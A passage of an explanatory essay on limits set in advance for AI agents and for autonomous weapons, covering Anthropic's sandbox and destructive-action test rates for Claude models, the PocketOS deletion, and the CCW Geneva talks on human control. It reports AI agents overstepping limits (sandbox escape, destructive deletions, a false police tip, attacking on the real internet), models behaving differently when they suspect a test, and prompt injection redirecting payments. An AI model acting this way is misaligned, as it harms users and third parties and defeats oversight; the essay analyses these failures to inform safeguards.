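Newer Claude models cross limits much less often in tests. In the most recent test, in November 2026, Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security reported the results in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on an Anthropic document, gives an earlier comparison of destructive actions in coding tasks, which includes the PocketOS model.

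| Test | Earlier model | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions in coding tasks | Opus 4.6: 40–48% | Mythos Preview: 18–25% |
| Severe harm in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident | Mythos 5: about 80% | Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5: about 30% |
| Using credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox | Mythos 5: 39% | Mythos 5.2: 3.1%; Opus 5.5: 3.3% |

These tests were designed to encourage models to exceed their limits, so the rates far overstate how often they would do so in ordinary work. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is too small to rank the two newest models, but the fall from 39% is large.

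A fall between one model and the next doesn't prove that safety training caused it, because developers change many things at once. Anthropic has some more direct evidence from an experiment with alignment training, which teaches a model to act as its developers intend. It added more of this training to the stage at which models learn by trying tasks and receiving rewards. The models then showed less biased reasoning, Anthropic's term for interpreting evidence in ways that justify carrying on, in a test they hadn't trained on. The experiment didn't measure how often the models crossed a limit. Yang and colleagues' work on tool choice, described earlier, did measure actions, and found that training more than halved a small model's use of needlessly powerful tools.

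It is less clear whether the improvement carries over to real work. In the simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. They might behave better on a system they believed was real. But Mythos 5 also stated that its environment was simulated when it was on the real internet, and it attacked. Mythos 5.2 says it suspects a test more often than other recent Claude models do, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. A model that behaves well because it thinks it is being tested could score 3.1% in the test and do worse in real work.

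### Where to put the enforcement

The evidence favours enforcing limits outside the agent when an action is easy to define and hard to undo. Railway's 48-hour delay applies to every deletion request, so Railway doesn't have to determine whether the request came from an agent that misunderstood its task, a thief with a stolen token or a tired employee. The inconvenience is small for most customers, who wait two days for their data to be permanently deleted.

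The delay works only if it covers every way to trigger the deletion. Railway already had a delay on its website, but the agent used a route without one. Abdelwahab recommends a newer connection for agents that offers a fixed set of tools and leaves no token on the user's computer, and writes that an agent therefore can't "go rogue" through it. That may be true of the connection itself, but an agent that found an old token in a file could still bypass it, so customers would also have to find and cancel their old tokens.

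Nobody can list every harmful action in advance, though. Anthropic's instructions covered logins, purchases and accounts but not a false tip about a murder. Blocking all form submissions would have prevented the tip, but an agent that books appointments or renews licences has to submit forms. A program can check a form's address but can't easily tell whether its contents are true. Preventing false submissions therefore depends on the agent's own honesty, perhaps with a reviewer that sees each submission before it goes out.

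Clearer instructions would help and take little effort. Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures by specifying the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundary, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). But users give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so the company also relies on training and on software that blocks dangerous actions.

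If training reduced an agent's errors to nearly zero, the case for relying on it more would be stronger. But, as with mines, confirming a very low failure rate takes thousands of trials, and these would have to resemble the situations the agent will meet. The September incidents involved a mixture of real and simulated clues that Anthropic had never tested. An agent might also be reliable enough to edit files that its user can restore, but not to hold a token that can delete the only copy. Unlike a missile out of contact, which has to enforce its own limits, an agent that needs Railway to delete a volume can always be made to wait.

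While Anthropic's suspension of internet access lasts, models in the company's internal evaluations can't send another false tip to the police. But its testers also can't see how the models behave on real websites, where these failures happened, and have to rely more on simulations that the models may recognise.

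## The Geneva text and whether limits set in advance are human control

A person who sets limits on a missile or an AI agent is often absent when it acts. Governments have argued for more than a decade about whether that person still controls what an autonomous weapon does. They hold the talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols each restrict particular weapons. The 1996 rules on scattered mines are one of these protocols, and many governments want another for autonomous weapons.

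The treaty's members agreed in 2013 to hold informal meetings on the subject, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and a Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017. The CCW has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. In 2023 the members asked the group to agree within three years on "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, drafted a text and revised it as governments objected.

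### The limits in the December 2025 draft

The draft of 18 December, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over lethal autonomous weapons. It lists measures that states should take to ensure this, including four that resemble an engagement box:

1. The people responsible for a weapon limit the types of target it may attack, how long and where it operates, and how many attacks it may make by itself.
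2. The weapon can't significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission.
3. People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
4. The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

The group had already agreed on some of this in its 2023 report, which Digital Watch notes called for limits on target types, duration and scope. The mine protocol sets a 30-day deadline and a maximum failure rate, but the draft gives no numbers. Its limits only have to help make a weapon's effects predictable and controllable enough for the people responsible. A navy could argue that a day-long search of an entire sea met this standard if its officers could show they knew what the missile might hit.

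The second measure protects the others. Suppose that in the 29th minute the missile's software extends the search by ten minutes, or lowers the standard for a radar match because it has found nothing. The officer's limits would then no longer describe what the missile may do. Progent, the permission system for AI agents, similarly requires approval for any change that adds permissions. The Geneva draft is looser because it covers only significant changes and doesn't define "significant". Ten extra minutes of searching might make no difference over empty water but could be disastrous near a port.

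The third measure lets a missile beyond radio contact qualify with only a timer.

### What survived in the adopted report

The group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, at a session that ran from 4 September into the early hours of 5 September. Most of the engagement box appears to have survived, but the restriction to military objects was gone by July. In August the ICRC asked governments, in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), to restore it as a restriction to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

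The other three measures were still in the draft when the final session opened. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the meeting on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty urged governments to keep them. Two days later the chair deleted a paragraph telling states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully. According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he said some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties states already had. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion.

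Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what further changes removed from the final version and blames Russia and the United States, among others. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that Austria complained the following week of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental last-minute changes from a few delegations.

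| Provision in the December draft | Position in the adopted report |
|---|---|
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks | Probably kept |
| No significant change of mission parameters without a person | Probably kept, since it was still there on the final evening |
| Deactivation, self-destruction or self-neutralisation | Probably kept |
| Defined perimeter and military objects only | Removed by July |
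| No manufacture, acquisition or transfer of weapons that can't comply with the law | Paragraph removed on 3 September |
| Regard for ethical considerations | Removed |
| Applying the rules to design and development | References to design and development removed |
| Human judgment and control to ensure compliance with international law in general | Narrowed to the law of armed conflict |

The evidence for the first three rows is indirect. Human Rights Watch doesn't list these measures among the losses, although days earlier it had asked governments to keep them. At the meeting where Austria complained, the chair said that the report specifies how people exercise control and judgment. Hours before the adoption, Turkey was still explaining how it understood the clause on mission parameters, according to a United Nations transcript. The final wording of all three may still be weaker than the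 December wording.

Removing design and development from the text could undermine the limits that remain. A commander can set a thirty-minute limit only if the designers gave the missile a reliable timer, and can keep the missile inside a set area despite counterfeit satellite signals only if it has a second way to navigate. National legal reviews may catch a weapon that lacks these features, but by then the state may have paid for it.

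The report also no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The ICRC had argued that human control means little unless a weapon's targeting functions are predictable and reliable. In the earlier shipping example, the officer would need to know how often the missile misidentifies civilian ships as warships to estimate the danger to them. The chair's summary suggests that a more general requirement remains: people must be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

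### Which weapons the report covers

Paragraph 25 of the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator. On the last evening, the chair recorded the group's understanding that people who choose a particular formation have chosen a specific group of targets. On the same understanding, a weapon still counts as autonomous if people choose only a class of objects and the weapon selects from within it.

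This is close to the distinction in the US directive, and it separates the two Brimstone crews described earlier. But the chair also said that a weapon's capability matters, whatever its designers intended. Brimstone has the same capability in both cases, so it's unclear whether the crew that has already seen its column of tanks is using an autonomous weapon.

Sari raises another difficulty in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026). The definition covers components "operating together", which might include a changing network of sensors and computers. If a missile takes its target data from whichever drone is nearest, its commander can set the time, area and target class before launch without knowing which drone's camera will supply the data used to match an object to that class.

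### Two more years of talks

The CCW's Review Conference ended early on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. It gave the expert group a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, according to the legal news site Jurist. Governments will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument should be binding. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that negotiators considered the outcome better than nothing, while many countries and humanitarian organisations had hoped for much more.

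The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law was enough. Turkey had said in September that the group's work shouldn't become the basis for a binding instrument. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states that supported negotiations in September, but the two counts use different criteria, so they don't show that 22 states changed position.

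For now, the limits in the September report create no new legal duties. A commander who launches a missile with no time limit may still break the existing law of armed conflict, for example if nobody can foresee what the missile will hit. Because the CCW will still work by consensus in 2028, the states that blocked a treaty mandate this year could do so again.

### The dispute over "human control"

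The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into this debate in 2013. Governments have never agreed on how much control is meaningful or when a person has to exercise it.

In March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Mako and Al-Thani, *Human Responsibility Retained*, Lieber Institute, 2026). US officials argue that the amount of judgment needed varies with the weapon and the mission. A system defending a base against drones may need less human input during an attack than a loitering munition in a city. On this view, commanders remain responsible because they set the mission parameters, lawyers review the weapon beforehand, and operators step in when necessary.

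Turkey accepts the words "control" and "judgment" but doesn't think they require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also wants autonomous functions allowed within parameters a person has authorized. Russia calls human control important but wants each state to choose its form. A shared standard would then require almost nothing, since a government could describe any arrangement as control.

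The final text may reflect the American objection. The chair and Turkey both spoke of "control and human judgment", which attaches "human" only to "judgment". Docherty had asked governments to attach it to both. A government could argue that a timer provides the control and an officer provides the judgment. A missile that is out of contact works roughly this way.

These positions support the view that a commander can make the necessary decision before launch, knowing the weapon and the setting and fixing the time, area and target class. If the missile then sinks a warship inside those limits, the sinking is the result of the commander's earlier decision.

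The opposing view is that nobody has judged the particular ship. Article 36 argued in *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) that the law expects human judgment about individual attacks. It warned that governments might stretch the idea of an "attack" to include larger areas and longer periods, so that one human decision covered more and more uses of force.

In an invented example, a commander releases weapons to destroy 40 armoured vehicles over two days. Striking 36 of them would kill no civilians, but the other four are parked beside homes, and striking each of those would kill ten. Judged as one attack, the operation kills 40 civilians, one per vehicle, which a commander might accept. But a commander who could judge each strike separately might refuse the four that kill ten civilians each. Approving the whole operation at once removes the chance to refuse those strikes.

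The ICRC takes a position between these two views. It accepts advance approval for things like warships and military radars, within strict limits, but wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon wouldn't seriously risk attacking civilians or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. Human Rights Watch also wants this ban, although the draft it urged governments to adopt in September didn't contain one.

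### How decisions work in ordinary attacks

Defenders of advance limits can point out, as Ekelhof does in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), that the last person involved in an ordinary attack may know little about the target. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see the building below. Other people chose the building and reviewed the attack, perhaps days before. Keeping a pilot in the cockpit therefore doesn't guarantee much control over the attack, and looking only at the pilot overlooks most of the people who exercise that control.

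Ekelhof's argument about where control lies is convincing, but it doesn't show that approving a class of targets is enough. In the bombing example, somebody chose that particular building, whereas people using a searching missile may have chosen only "warships" and not the particular ship it sinks.

Approving each target can also involve very little judgment. Mako and Al-Thani cite accounts of Lavender, an Israeli system that generated tens of thousands of potential human targets in Gaza. They write that operators often spent about 20 seconds on each one, and that the reported error rate was 10%. At that speed, one operator would get through 1,000 names in about five and a half hours, and about 100 of them would be wrong unless the operator caught the mistakes. A staff that spent a day studying an empty stretch of sea before approving "warships" as a type of target might exercise more judgment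 than that.

Both sides are right about some cases, depending on whether the members of the class differ in ways that matter. Approving the class also settles the decision about each object if every object in the box that could match the profile would be a lawful target with no civilians nearby. It doesn't settle each decision if some tanks are in fields and others are between apartment blocks.

### Two conditions for meaningful human control

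The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more precise test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted its two conditions for machines from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own.

The first, called tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. One way to test this is to change a fact that would change those people's minds and see whether the system's behaviour also changes. If the officer would hold fire because a ship had surrendered, a system that tracked the officer's reasons would hold fire too.

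The second, called tracing, requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must be able to understand the system's capabilities and possible effects, and must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. A drunk driver, for example, may be in no state to make a decision at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible because of the earlier, sober decision to drink before driving.

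The conditions don't require anyone to watch the system continuously, so an engagement box could satisfy them. Consider two invented boxes.

The first is a circle of sea 7.5 km in radius, and the missile may search it for ten minutes. An aircraft saw an enemy warship at the centre two minutes before launch. At 20 knots, the ship can travel 7.4 km before the search ends, so it can't leave the circle. No other vessel is within 20 km of the centre at launch, so even a boat doing 40 knots couldn't reach the circle in time.

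The second box is 1,000 km² of land beside a town, where a weapon may attack armoured vehicles for 48 hours. People drive in and out all day, and the fighting may move into the streets.

Even the sea box doesn't pass a strict tracking test. If the warship surrendered in the fifth minute, the missile would still attack, even though the officer would have a decisive reason to hold fire. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply their conditions to people and machines together. The officer chose a short search of nearly empty water partly because such a reason was unlikely to arise within ten minutes. The missile is no more responsive to such reasons in this box than in a larger one, but its failure to respond is much less likely to matter. That seems enough to call the attack controlled, as long as the officer treats the chance of surrender as a real risk.

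In the box near the town, the commander's reasons could change many times. A vehicle may be in a field at noon and outside a school at three. Its crew may abandon it, or another vehicle with the same hull may be an ambulance. The commander can turn some of these reasons into limits, for example by excluding the streets or an area around the school. But the weapon would still not respond to any reason that nobody had foreseen or that its sensors couldn't detect.

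Tracing is straightforward at sea if the officer is well trained, because the officer knows how the missile searches and what is on the water, and made the decision twelve minutes or less before the strike. Near the town, the order would also carry a commander's name, but that isn't enough if the relevant knowledge is split between people. The engineer who knows that the sensor confuses ambulances with troop carriers may never have seen the map, and the planner who knows the town may know nothing about the sensor. Scattered knowledge of this kind also contributed to the Patriot shootdown of the Tornado.

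This is also a weakness in the American emphasis on accountability. A government can make a commander accountable for every strike by issuing an order, but tracing depends on whether the commander could have understood the likely effects before launch. A commander who couldn't might still be punished for a strike without having had control over it.

### Three types of control

SIPRI and the ICRC took a more practical approach in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020) by Boulanin, Davison and colleagues. They describe three types of control:

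- Controls on the weapon's parameters of use limit its targets, the time and area in which it operates, and its effects. They can also include a way to deactivate it.
- Controls on the environment keep civilians and protected objects away from the weapon, for instance with fences, warnings or exclusion zones.
- Controls through human–machine interaction let people supervise the weapon and intervene.

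An engagement box mostly belongs to the first type. Because of the other two, the same limits can be adequate in one place but not in another. No operator can intervene once a missile is beyond radio contact, so its user has to rely on the first two types. At sea, the user can choose nearly empty water, or warn ships to stay away if the warning wouldn't alert the enemy. Near a town, the user can't fence off 1,000 km² and may be unable to evacuate it safely, so only the parameters of use remain.

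The Geneva text is also strongest on the first type, limits on the weapon itself. The provisions that will probably remain are mostly limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks, along with some way to stop the weapon. The December requirement for a defined perimeter came closest to controlling the environment, but a perimeter restricts where the weapon goes and doesn't keep civilians out. If the negotiators keep only the first type in 2027 and 2028, commanders could draw a box around a crowded road that is just as strict as one around an empty sea.

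### The same question for AI agents

For an ordinary purchase, setting limits in advance can amount to making the decision. If the traveller lists one shoe by product ID, names three shops and sets a cap of $120, it hardly matters which shop the agent chooses, as long as all three deliver and accept returns. The request "sort out my overdue bills" is different because one bill may be fraudulent, and approving bill payments in general doesn't tell the agent whether the user would have approved that one.

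An agent can pass the tracking test in ways a missile can't. It might read that a manufacturer has recalled the shoes and decide not to buy them, even though the mandate allows the purchase. But prompt injection makes an agent respond to an attacker's reasons instead of the user's, as when it pays the attacker because of a line hidden in an email.

Tracing can also fail in ordinary office software. After the PocketOS deletion, people could follow each step that led to it, but beforehand perhaps nobody knew both what the founder's token could do and that the agent might use it. This is a weaker failure than one in which nobody could have known, because the founder could have checked the token's scope.

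Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people should get credit. It doesn't cover weapons, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, and most shopping agents wouldn't be high-risk. Most of these requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to delay them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

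Limits set in advance are not enough to satisfy Article 14, which requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Depending on the circumstances, they must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it goes wrong, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also remain aware that people tend to trust automated results too much. The oversight should match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so the article doesn't require people to approve every step, which they tend to do too easily.

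Suppose a company's agent screens 2,000 job applications overnight. A stop button is little use if the recruiter is asleep and the agent sends rejections as it goes. If the agent only scores the applications and the company holds all rejections until the recruiter reviews them the next day, the recruiter can still change the results. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions works the same way.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement on AI safety research priorities, points to least privilege as a safeguard for agents. In the terms that SIPRI and the ICRC use for weapons, this is a control on parameters of use. An agent that can only read applications and write scores can't email the files to a stranger or change the payroll. It could still give a low score to everyone who had taken time off to care for a child without exceeding its permissions. To find that mistake, the recruiter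 would have to read some of the low-scoring applications before the rejections went out.
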